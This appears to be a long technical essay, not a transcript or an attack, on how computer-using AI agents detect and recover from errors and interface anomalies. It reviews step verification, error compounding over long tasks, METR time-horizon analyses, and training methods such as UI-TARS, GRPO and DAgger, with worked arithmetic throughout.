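Success rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%, which is within the variation between runs, so most stale actions can't have made the task fail. NightWatch cancelled only 0.03 actions per task. Either it missed most of the stale ones, or the measure, which relies on changes in the screen, counts many that did no harm. On the 49 changing pages, NightWatch raised success from 39.5% to 44.2%. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the unmodified agent scored 33.3% when Su and colleagues rebuilt it with the same two-second pause, and that 6.2-point difference between two versions of the same method is larger than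 the claimed 4.7-point improvement.

### Checking after each action

A check just before the click can't show whether the click worked. For that, the agent has to look afterwards and know what it is looking for, which suggests a simple algorithm:

1. State the expected effect. Before clicking Search, the agent writes, "A list of trains from Leeds to York will appear."
2. Act.
3. Wait for the page to settle, then compare the new screen with the prediction.
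4. Continue if they match. If nothing happened and the action is safe to repeat, retry. If the action led somewhere wrong and there is a way back, undo it. Otherwise, ask the user.

The condition on retrying matters most when money is involved. If the agent clicks "Pay" and sees no response, the payment may already have gone through, and clicking again could buy a second ticket. The agent should check the user's account for an order before it tries again, or ask the user.

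The comparison also needs more than two possible results. The prompt for the step checker in *EchoPath* (2026) lists four: succeeded, progressed, pending and blocked. "Pending" allows more time for a slow page, and "progressed" covers a partial result, such as a Save dialog that has opened before anything is saved. Under the same prompt, the checker must not infer success from indirect signs, such as an icon indicating that a program is running. Another agent's prompt, reproduced in *Lost in Recovery* (2026), covers clicks that have no visible effect. If a click on Firefox opens no window, the agent should first wait and take another screenshot, then adjust where it clicks if there is still no window.

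VeriGUI, the phone agent that Zhang and colleagues built, follows much of this algorithm. Each turn has four parts, which they call thinking, verification, action and expectation. The model compares the screen with its last prediction and labels the result "success" or "no change". After "success" it carries on with the task, and after "no change" it works out what went wrong and tries to correct it. It then predicts the effect of its new action and checks that prediction on the next turn.

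In one example, a user wants to hear a relaxation track. The agent waits five seconds for the track to start by itself, sees the same search page as before, and concludes that the app needs input. It then types the track's name into the search bar.

To discourage wishful verdicts, the training penalises one kind of mistake more than the other. A correct verdict earns 1 point, a false "no change" loses 0.5, and a false "success" loses 2. If p is the chance that the last action failed, the expected scores are

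"success": (1 − p) × 1 − p × 2 = 1 − 3p

"no change": p × 1 − (1 − p) × 0.5 = 1.5p − 0.5

The two are equal when p is one third. To score best on these points alone, the model should report a failure whenever it estimates that the chance of one is above a third. If the penalties were equal, the threshold would be a half.

To test recovery, Zhang and colleagues showed models an unchanged phone screen along with a history stating that they had just acted. They counted how often each model repeated the failed action and how often it chose the correct one instead. The last column below shows accuracy on ordinary steps from the same dataset:

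| Model | Repeated the failed action | Chose the correct action | Correct on ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.0% | 21.9% | 23.1% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 13.4% | 45.5% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.5% | 34.1% | 42.8% |
| VeriGUI-7B | 15.6% | 52.5% | 51.1% |

VeriGUI-7B, which was trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was much better at recovery than that base model. It also improved on ordinary steps, so general skill explains part of the gain. GPT-5.1 repeated itself least but seldom chose the correct action. Its recovery score was close to its accuracy on ordinary steps, so it may have struggled to match the one action that the dataset counts as correct, rather than noticed failures without knowing what to do.

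A smaller version of VeriGUI provides better evidence that practice with failures helps. With ordinary training, it had 42.6% accuracy on normal steps and a 29.7% recovery rate. Adding invented failures to the training raised the recovery rate to 45.5% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 41.7%.

VeriGUI-7B also did better than its base model in live tests without planted failures. It completed 25.1% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of real phone apps, compared with 14.9% for the base model. These scores don't separate the benefit of checking from the benefit of better ordinary steps.

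The recovery test covers only actions that had no effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out clicks that open the wrong page, pages that load partially, and apps that crash. VeriGUI has no separate verdict for any of these. Its algorithm also automatically marks the first step as a success. If a task begins with the wrong menu open, as in *WorldGUI*, the agent has no earlier prediction to compare with the screen.

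### What checking costs

VeriGUI-7B took 2.40 seconds per step, against 1.29 for the model it started from, because it wrote its verdicts and predictions as text. It needed fewer steps, so a whole run took only 29% longer, 14.6 seconds instead of 11.3. A separate checking model, such as the observer in *AgentHijack*, adds another model call. Xu estimates that having a large model check the screen before each click would take about 5 seconds. The screenshot would be out of date by the time the model approved the click.

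Checks also raise false alarms. A correct click can leave the screen unchanged. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) includes an example in its prompt, in which the agent picks a colour before drawing. *OSExpert* (2026) describes a click meant to open a sidebar that was already open. An agent that mistakes either case for a failure may try to correct something that was already right.

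Because most actions succeed, even a fairly accurate checker can be wrong in half of its alarms. Suppose 5% of actions fail, and the checker catches 90% of those failures but also flags 5% of the successful actions. In 1,000 actions, it catches 45 of the 50 failures and wrongly flags about 48 of the 950 successes. Buying the train ticket takes twelve actions, so the checker would raise 0.57 false alarms per purchase on average. An agent limited to 15 steps can make only a few needless corrections before it runs out.

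The opposite error, approving a failure, is harder to fix because the checker may make the same mistake as the agent. If a model misreads 8.15 as 8.45 when choosing a train, it may well misread it again when checking the booking. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) asked models from more than 13 families to judge agents' work on websites, desktops and robots. The models approved work too readily, and in the worst cases they detected only half of the failures. This bias persisted when the agent and the judge used different models, and it was stronger when the judge had to give a plain verdict of success or failure.

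Their remedy resembles VeriGUI's predictions. The judge first sees only the instructions and the opening screenshot, and describes what good work on the task would look like. It then assesses what the agent did. This improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points. When Andrade and colleagues used such a judge to supervise UI-TARS-1.5 during *OSWorld* tasks, the agent's success rate rose by 5 points, a relative gain of 22%. These judges mostly assessed long stretches of work, so their error rates may not apply to checks on single clicks.

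A checker can also use evidence beyond the screenshot. For example, the checker in *EchoPath* accepts a record of a newly completed download, which doesn't depend on reading the screen correctly. For the train ticket, the equivalent would be a booking confirmation in the user's email with the right date and time.

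## How one small error becomes a failed task

When an agent makes a booking, one unnoticed error, such as a wrong date in the form, can spoil every step after it. A confirmation email shows whether the booking worked, but it arrives only after the last step. How often an error spoils the task depends on the task's length and on what the agent does after a mistake.

### Success over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then

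P(success) = p^n

At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds only 36% of the time (0.95^20), and the twelve-action train ticket 54%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps H that an agent completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has an even chance of completing about 13 steps in a row. At 99% it has an even chance of completing 69, and at 99.9%, 693. The last two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps, yet one can complete tasks ten times as long as the other.

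Now let the agent catch and undo a share r of its errors. A step ruins the task only if the agent errs and also fails to repair the error, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), so

P(success) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^n

If the agent repairs 80% of its errors (r = 0.8), the failure rate per step drops from 5% to 1%, and the 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time. This holds only if every repaired step is correct. In practice, the agent has to take the step again and may get it wrong again, which lowers the success rate to 81%.

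In this formula, catching 80% of errors is worth exactly as much as making 80% fewer. Halving the errors, which might take a much better model, raises success only to 60%. Recovery also protects against anomalies, because an agent has no control over how many banners and slow pages a site produces. Suppose a disturbed site doubles the agent's error rate:

| | 5% errors (clean) | 10% errors (disturbed) | Retention ratio |
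|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 36% | 12% | 0.34 |
| 80% of errors caught | 82% | 67% | 0.82 |

The share r is an average over very different errors. An agent can close an unwanted window but may be unable to undo a payment. If the last of the 20 steps is "Pay" and no error on that step can be undone, the success rate falls from 82% to 78%.

### What demonstrations leave out

Imitation learning trains a model to copy what a person did in each situation. A person booking a ticket usually dismisses the cookie banner on the first try, so recordings rarely show the "Manage preferences" window or how to close it. An agent that opens this window by mistake has had little training on what to do next, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

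Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010. Suppose that, in the states an expert visits, the agent departs from the expert's choice with probability at most ε at each step. Suppose also that each step has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst possible. If J is the expected total cost over T steps, then

J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

By step t, the agent has made a mistake with probability at most tε. Training doesn't guarantee anything about its behaviour after a mistake, so the bound assumes the full cost of 1 at every later step. Adding up tε over all T steps gives εT(T + 1)/2, which is never more than T²ε. With a 1% error rate and the twelve-action ticket, T²ε is 1.44. Doubling the length of the task quadruples this to 5.76.

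Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). As *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes the method, the agent and the expert share control while the software records the states they reach. The expert marks the right action for each state, and the agent retrains on everything recorded so far. After a few rounds the training data would include the preferences window and the way out of it. The bound becomes

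J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error of the best available policy (a rule for choosing actions) on the states recorded during training. The term u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

This guarantee requires an expert who can label any state the agent reaches. It also requires a "no-regret" learning method, meaning its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the guarantee covers only the best policy that training produces.

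The value of u depends on how reversible mistakes are. If leaving the preferences window takes two steps, u is 2 and the extra cost for the ticket is about 0.24, plus the constant. If a wrong click is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound grows with T² again. DAgger teaches an agent what to do after an error, but some errors, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, can't be undone.

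Both results are upper limits on error, so an agent may do much better. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods. A language model starts with far more general knowledge than those agents had. The phone agent VeriGUI still fits the pattern, since practice with invented failures improved its recovery but not its ordinary steps. Reinforcement learning also lets an agent practise on states that its own mistakes produce.

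### When earlier mistakes stay in the context

The recovery formula doesn't account for the traces a repaired error can leave. An agent that clicks the wrong button and goes back usually still has that click in its context. Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's past errors make new ones more likely.

In one test, models received a dictionary that assigned each five-letter word a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model was given a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even so, the chance that the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

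Longer contexts explain part of the decline. To isolate the rest, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of past errors rose. The researchers call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to follow errors with more errors.

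Larger models handled long contexts better, but not past errors. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have hundreds of billions of parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but got worse as the number of errors in the history increased. Telling models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem either.

Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. By contrast with the other models, the Qwen3 models with thinking switched on kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may orient a model towards succeeding rather than continuing the text, or that earlier turns may influence the model less because its earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. Removing the history also helped models without thinking.

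Adding numbers is very different from using a browser, but Sinha and colleagues report the same effect in more realistic tests, including the simulated shop WebShop. As a made-up example, suppose the agent that errs on 5% of steps and repairs 80% of its errors starts erring on 10% of steps after its first error. Its success rate over 20 steps falls from 82% to 77%. The drop is modest because most runs contain few errors, and it would be larger on a site that keeps causing them.

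### Repeating an action that failed

If a click on Search does nothing, the next screenshot looks almost the same as the one that led the model to click, so it may click again. The first click is now also in its history, and if the model tends to continue patterns in its context, each repetition makes the next more likely. This last point is inferred from the number task, since Sinha and colleagues didn't study loops of this kind.

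Some indirect evidence supports this. In the recovery test of VeriGUI and other models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated the failed action 23.5% of the time. If that rate stayed constant, only about 1.3% of failed clicks would lead to three repetitions in a row. Yet in the study of phone agents cited earlier, most failed runs timed out in such loops. The comparison is loose because the agents were different, but it suggests that either the chance of repeating grows with each repetition or agents get stuck on some screens almost every time.

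When an agent loops because it misreads the screen the same way each time, retrying doesn't help and uses up its limited steps. If the retries were independent and each had a 50% chance of working, at least one of three would work 87.5% of the time.

A scaffold can detect the simplest loops by comparing actions and screens. If the agent has clicked the same point twice and the screen hasn't changed, the scaffold can block a third click and prompt the agent to try another approach. It should make an exception for waiting, since a slow page may require several waits in a row. Clearing the history is riskier for a computer-using agent than for a model adding numbers, because it may remove the record that the agent has already clicked "Pay". The scaffold could more safely replace the failed attempts with a short note that clicking Search had no effect.

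### A constant rate of failure

If every step carries the same risk, success should fall predictably as tasks get longer. The best-known data for testing this come from METR, a research non-profit that times skilled people on tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by the time skilled people need, at which a fitted curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. This horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone.

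Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need. This is p^n with human minutes in place of steps. If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, then

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an agent's 50% horizon is h, its 80% horizon t satisfies t/h = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should therefore have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes.

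Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He found that his curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fitted the prediction much less well. On METR's original set of tasks, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes and its 50% horizon 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. METR has since enlarged the set and corrected a statistical mistake. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the figures in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, and the last two columns below follow from them:

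| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon (95% interval) | Ratio | 80% horizon at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 49 min (21–105) | 0.17 | 95 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 66 min (32–132) | 0.19 | 114 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 70 min (27–170) | 0.10 | 232 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 90 min (52–159) | 0.23 | 124 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 54 min (24–109) | 0.16 | 110 min |
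| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 h | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) | 0.18 | 5.6 h |

All six ratios are below the constant-rate prediction of 0.322, but the evidence from any one model is weak. The prediction lies inside the interval for four of the six models and at the edge of the interval for GPT-5.4. The models also took the same tasks, so an oddity in those tasks could push all six ratios in the same direction. The newest models are missing, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, including the 50% figure for Mythos Preview.

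Some of the gap may come from METR's method of calculation. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results and reads both horizons from it, so

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

where β is the steepness of the curve. Ord's ratio of 0.322 corresponds to a β of about 1.2, and Opus 4.6's ratio of 0.10 to about 0.6. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve and push the horizons apart. METR (2026) recalculated the figures for Opus 4.6 as if it had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon rose to more than two hours, so the ratio more than doubled, to at least 0.22.

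But Opus 4.6 failed some of those easy tasks, which the constant-rate model can't easily explain. Under that model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours should fail a 15-minute task only 1.4% of the time.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Averaging easy and hard tasks can lower the ratio even if the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 24 hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the other half. Its average success rate is

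P(success) = ½ × 2^(−t/24) + ½ × 2^(−t/1)

with t in hours. This reaches 80% at 41 minutes and 50% at about 3 hours 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.20. The hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths. At longer lengths the agent has failed nearly all of them, and the easy tasks keep the average up.

METR's repeated runs show that an agent's chance of success varies between tasks that take people a similar amount of time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance on each of these tasks, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs across METR's data were all successes or all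 failures. A model that treated runs as independent, and based the chance of success only on the agent and the time the task takes a person, predicted about 60%.

They also found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. This doesn't fit a constant failure rate, under which an agent that succeeds on 50% of 30-minute tasks should succeed on 95% of two-minute ones.

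Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. He was persuaded by Hamilton (2026), who had fitted a curve that lets the risk of failure change over time:

P(success) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Ord puts k at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.322^(1/0.6), or 0.15, which is much closer to the recent figures.

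That doesn't mean an agent becomes safer as it works. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of tasks with different constant rates can produce exactly the same curve. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Repeated runs can help distinguish the two explanations. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. It should be lower if the risk falls during a task and higher if the risk rises. Zhao found no clear case of a falling risk in METR's data and some signs of a rising one. For the five strongest models on the original tasks, the 95% intervals all indicated a rising risk, but on the newer set the result did not hold when only tasks with measured human times were included. The test also assumes that a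 one-hour task resembles the first half of a two-hour task, which METR's data can't confirm, and Zhao notes that difficulty may grow faster than human time.

### Steps that fail together

The p^n model also underestimates how many tasks an agent completes when errors cluster. Suppose an agent never errs on half of all websites but errs on 10% of steps on the other half, where a cookie banner keeps reappearing. Its average accuracy is still 95% per step, so the model predicts that it will complete 36% of 20-step tasks. It actually completes 56%, because the errors are concentrated in half of the runs and the other half have none.

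The formula p^n already assumes that the first mistake is fatal, so poor recovery can't make the true success rate any lower. The newsletter of the software company TinyFish therefore gives the wrong reason for calling p^n too optimistic. It cites an unreviewed synthesis of 27 papers, which proposes that agents seldom back out of an early mistake. The formula is too optimistic only if p was measured on easy or early steps and accuracy falls later even when no earlier step has failed. In the number task, long contexts lowered the smaller models' accuracy even without earlier errors.

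METR's results mostly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they offer little direct evidence about pop-ups or moving buttons. The time a task takes a person may also be a worse guide to how hard it is for an agent when the task involves a graphical interface. In *ComponentBench*, agents failed most of the pane-resizing tasks that people finished almost at once.

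## What operator-style agents changed in training and at run time

Developers can make a computer-using agent cope better with anomalies by training the model to handle them, or by changing the software around the model to give it more steps, another tool or a person to ask. The software changes may help an agent buy a train ticket more often even if its model is no better at closing cookie banners. Operator and its successors combined both approaches, so it is hard to tell how much the models themselves improved.

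### What OpenAI disclosed about Operator's model

OpenAI says the model behind Operator combines the vision of GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time, with reasoning developed through reinforcement learning. The model sees past screenshots as well as the current one, so it has the information to notice that a click changed nothing. It uses the same mouse and keyboard actions everywhere, so what it learns about closing a window on one site may also help on another.

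OpenAI says the model can handle errors and adapt to unexpected changes, but the announcement doesn't explain how training produced this ability. It gives no details of the training tasks, the reward rule or the amount of practice, and doesn't say whether the model encountered pop-ups, slow pages or expired logins during training. It also reports no *ablation*, a test in which developers add or remove one component to measure its effect.

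OpenAI says the model struggled with interfaces it had rarely used in training, where it often fell back on trial and error. Its success elsewhere is therefore due at least partly to familiarity with the interfaces. To learn how developers train agents to recover from errors, we have to look at systems whose makers published their methods.

### Training on mistakes and their repair

The best-documented early example is UI-TARS, which ByteDance released in the same month as Operator. Ordinary demonstrations leave out mistakes, so Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected examples of them by running the agent on hundreds of virtual computers and asking annotators to find the steps where it went wrong.

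The annotators produced two kinds of example. In an *error-correction* example, they replaced the mistaken action with the right one. In a *post-reflection* example, they left the mistake in place and showed what the agent should do next. Qin and colleagues describe an agent that tries to bookmark a web page but clicks the close button instead. The error-correction example shows the agent clicking the bookmark button, and the post-reflection example shows it reopening the page to try again.

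On the rail site, an error-correction example would teach the agent to click "Reject all" instead of "Manage preferences". A post-reflection example would start with the preferences window already open and teach the agent to close it.

The model first learns to copy only the corrected steps. A further stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), also uses the mistakes. For each pair of actions, training tries to reduce this loss:

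loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(a′)/π₀(a′)) − ln(π(a)/π₀(a))])

In this formula, a′ is the corrected action and a is the mistaken one. π is the probability the model now assigns to an action, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model must stay to its starting point.

Suppose the preferences window is open and the model starts with a 10% chance of closing it and a 40% chance of clicking Search again. After training, these chances are 30% and 20%. The first has tripled and the second has halved, so with β set to 1 the expression inside σ is ln(3/0.5), or ln 6. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.15.

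With a limit of 15 steps, DPO raised the larger UI-TARS model's *OSWorld* score from 18.8% to 22.7% and the smaller one's from 17.7% to 18.7%. The smaller gain is about four tasks out of 369. These figures don't measure the full value of training on mistakes, because the models had already learned from corrected steps before DPO began. They also don't show whether the agent recovered more often or made fewer mistakes. VeriGUI's training on invented failures provides more direct evidence of better recovery.

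UI-TARS was also trained to describe the differences between two consecutive screenshots and judge whether a click or keystroke had occurred. Some pairs showed changes that no action had caused, such as an animation or a page refresh. An agent needs to interpret such changes to tell the result of its own click from a banner that happened to appear at the same moment, but Qin and colleagues didn't measure the effect of this training separately.

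For the next version, ByteDance had people correct the agent while it worked. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system in which the current model proposes an action in a live environment, and an annotator accepts it or substitutes a better one. The recordings therefore cover situations that this model gets into, much as in DAgger. ByteDance also recorded novices thinking aloud as they worked through unfamiliar tasks, which captured the trial and error that expert demonstrations leave out.

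### Reinforcement learning on live tasks

Even with good corrections, an annotator can cover only a small share of the ways a task can go wrong. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts whole tasks and learns from the results. One common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the agent try the same task several times and scores every attempt. Each attempt then receives an *advantage*, which measures how its score compares with the rest of the group:

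A = (r − mean) / sd

Here r is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation (sd) are those of the group's scores. Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose an agent tries to reach the rail site's payment page eight times. It closes the banner and succeeds twice, scoring 1 each time, and gets stuck in the other six attempts, which score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If seven attempts had succeeded, each success would have an advantage of 0.38 and the one failure would have an advantage of −2.65. The advantage is therefore larger in magnitude for whichever result is rarer on that task.

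Every action in an attempt shares the same advantage. If the agent opens the preferences window by mistake, closes it and still succeeds, training rewards both the mistake and the correction. This should average out over many attempts, because mistakes are more common in failed ones. *ColorAgent* (2025) instead compares alternative responses at a single step, which ties the reward more closely to one action. *UI-Mem* (2026) trains phone agents with only a 0 or 1 reward at the end of the task, as in the rail example.

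With this formula, the agent learns nothing when an anomaly makes it fail all eight attempts, because every score is 0 and none is above the average. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *ARPO*, met this problem when they trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on *OSWorld*. They ran 256 virtual computers in parallel and made eight attempts at each task. Before training, they kept only the 128 tasks that the agent had solved at least once in 16 tries. Even a task that the agent solves one time in 16 produces a group of eight failures about 60% of the time (0.9375^8).

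To fix this, the researchers stored successful attempts and, when every attempt in a group failed, replaced one of the failures with an earlier success at the same task. GRPO alone raised the *OSWorld* score from 23.5% to 26.0%, and adding the stored successes raised it to 29.9%. In one run, the trained agent was asked to make the 2 in "H2O" a subscript. It clicked the superscript button by mistake, then pressed Ctrl+Z to undo it. The success rate on that task rose from 25% to 62.5%.

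But the 128 training tasks also belong to the benchmark that produced these scores. In a stricter test, Lu and colleagues trained on 32 tasks and held back the other 96:

| | 32 practised tasks | 96 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| GRPO | 68.8% | 52.1% |
| GRPO with stored successes | 81.3% | 56.3% |

The agent's successes rose from 14 to 26 on the 32 tasks it had practised, and from 53 to 54 on new tasks. It learned the practised tasks well, but there is no sign that it learned a general habit of checking and repairing its work.

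Broader practice seems to carry over better to other settings. ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 on tasks from 690 websites, among other sources. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a browser benchmark from 83.7% to 88.2%. It also raised the OSWorld score from 43.0% to 47.5% and the score on the phone benchmark AndroidWorld from 64.6% to 73.3%, even though most of the practice took place in a browser. ByteDance used an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), because it gave higher and steadier rewards than GRPO in early trials. In PPO, a second model predicts how well an attempt will turn out, and training compares the result with that prediction rather than with other attempts.

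Some features of this training limit what the agent could learn about anomalies. ByteDance excluded websites that were inaccessible or required a login, so the agent can't have practised much with login pages on these tasks. For open-ended web tasks, UI-TARS-2 itself judged whether an attempt had succeeded, using the text history and the last five screenshots. On 300 attempts labelled by people, it had an F1 score of 83.8, which combines the share of its approvals that were right with the share of real successes it found. It still approved a fairly large share of failures. ByteDance argues that training worked anyway because failed attempts contain many correct steps. These mistaken approvals could do more harm to learning recovery, since an agent that treats a failed click as successful may be rewarded for stopping there.

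### Whether ordinary practice makes agents robust

Every gain so far came from tests without planted anomalies, so it could reflect greater capability and no change in robustness. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, offer the closest thing to a direct comparison. They used 236 phone tasks and a program that disturbs the agent while it works. They trained GUI-Owl-7B with GRPO on undisturbed tasks, then trained separate copies on tasks with one kind of disturbance each:

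| Test condition | Before training | Trained on clean tasks | Trained with this disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 63.1% | 69.9% | 69.5% (average of all copies) |
| Pop-ups, alerts and app jumps | 43.2% | 45.3% | 54.2% |
| Part of the screen obscured | 57.6% | 58.9% | 66.5% |
| Click redirected to the wrong place | 59.3% | 62.7% | 67.4% |
| Screen stops responding | 42.4% | 42.8% | 44.9% |
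| Agent caught in a loop | 35.6% | 36.0% | 36.4% |

Training on clean tasks raised the score without interruptions by 6.8 points but the score with pop-ups and other interruptions by only 2.1, so the retention ratio for interruptions fell slightly, from 0.68 to 0.65. Training with interruptions raised the ratio to about 0.78, with almost no loss of performance on clean tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B showed the same pattern. Its score with interruptions rose from 28.0% to 29.2% after clean training and to 36.4% after training with interruptions.

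One task is worth 0.4 points here, so most of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. The nine-point advantage from practising with interruptions is more convincing because the other model gained seven points in the same way. But each copy faced the kind of disturbance it had practised on. Learning to dismiss one program's pop-ups may not prepare an agent for a frozen page or even pop-ups of a different design.

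Neither kind of training much improved how agents handled loops. Gan and colleagues think agents rely too heavily on the current screen and make poor use of what happened earlier. That would explain why agents can learn to close a window in front of them but not to notice that they have seen the same three screens twice.

The same experiments cast doubt on whether reasoning generally makes agents more robust. Gan and colleagues tested matched models with and without extended thinking. Averaged over the disturbances, Qwen3-VL-8B kept 90% of its clean success rate with thinking and 89% without it, while GUI-Owl-1.5-32B kept 90% with thinking and 91% without it. In the loop test, both Qwen models scored lower with thinking and both GUI-Owl-1.5 models scored higher. Reasoning over past screenshots can let an agent spot an anomaly, but it seldom helped these models keep more of their clean success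 rate.

Operator's model may have had better practice than any of these. If OpenAI trained it on live websites, it would have encountered cookie banners and slow pages without anyone adding them on purpose. OpenAI hasn't described its training tasks, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

### More steps and more attempts

The simplest change at run time is to let the agent take more steps. With a limit of 50 steps instead of 15, an agent buying the ticket has 38 actions to spare instead of three. OpenAI reports that its model's *OSWorld* score rose with the number of steps allowed, and ByteDance found the same for UI-TARS-2.

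How much an agent gains from extra steps depends on how it uses them. Increasing the limit from 15 to 50 steps raised the larger UI-TARS model's score from 22.7% to 24.6%, while Claude's rose by about seven points. Claude may have needed more steps to finish tasks it was already doing correctly, or it may have recovered from more mistakes, but it isn't clear from the scores which. A higher limit doesn't help an agent that is stuck in a loop.

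A developer can also run the whole task several times and keep the best result. In *Behavior Judge*, which Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) present in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, a model chooses among ten attempts. The procedure works like this:

1. The agent attempts the task ten times, starting each attempt afresh.
2. For every action, a model compares the screenshots from before and after and writes down what changed. If the action was a click, the first image has a mark at the spot and the second comes with an enlarged view of it. The software waits three seconds before taking the second screenshot, so that slow changes have time to appear.
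3. The notes for each attempt become a short account of what the agent did, together with the opening and final screenshots.
4. A judge reads all ten accounts side by side and picks one.

This raised the *OSWorld* score from 62.6% to 69.9% with GPT-5 as the agent's model, and from 49.8% to 60.2% with the smaller GPT-5 Mini. The gain depended heavily on the method of judging. When a different judge rated each of GPT-5 Mini's ten attempts separately and the software kept the top-rated one, the score was 50.4%, barely better than a single attempt.

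Running several attempts helps when the outcome varies by chance, for instance when a banner appears just before a click on some attempts but not on others. It helps much less when the agent misreads the same banner every time. If each GPT-5 attempt had an independent 62.6% chance of success on every task, at least one of the ten would almost always succeed. The actual score was 69.9%, so the agent failed some tasks nearly every time, the judge often chose the wrong attempt, or both.

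The method also requires a computer that the developer can copy and reset, because ten attempts on a live rail site could reserve ten seats or buy ten tickets. The agent could stop each attempt at the payment page and let the judge choose which one continues, but the site might still hold a seat for every attempt. Running ten attempts also takes a lot of compute. One attempt averaged about 35 model calls and 15 minutes, so ten use roughly 350 calls before the judging begins, though they can run at the same time.

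### Using something other than the screen

The text-based browser and command line in ChatGPT agent let it avoid some anomalies. The text browser may be able to read train times from a page's text even when a banner covers the timetable. A single command can rename 200 files, replacing hundreds of clicks, each of which could miss. These benefits follow from how the tools work, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the agent with and without these tools on tasks with anomalies.

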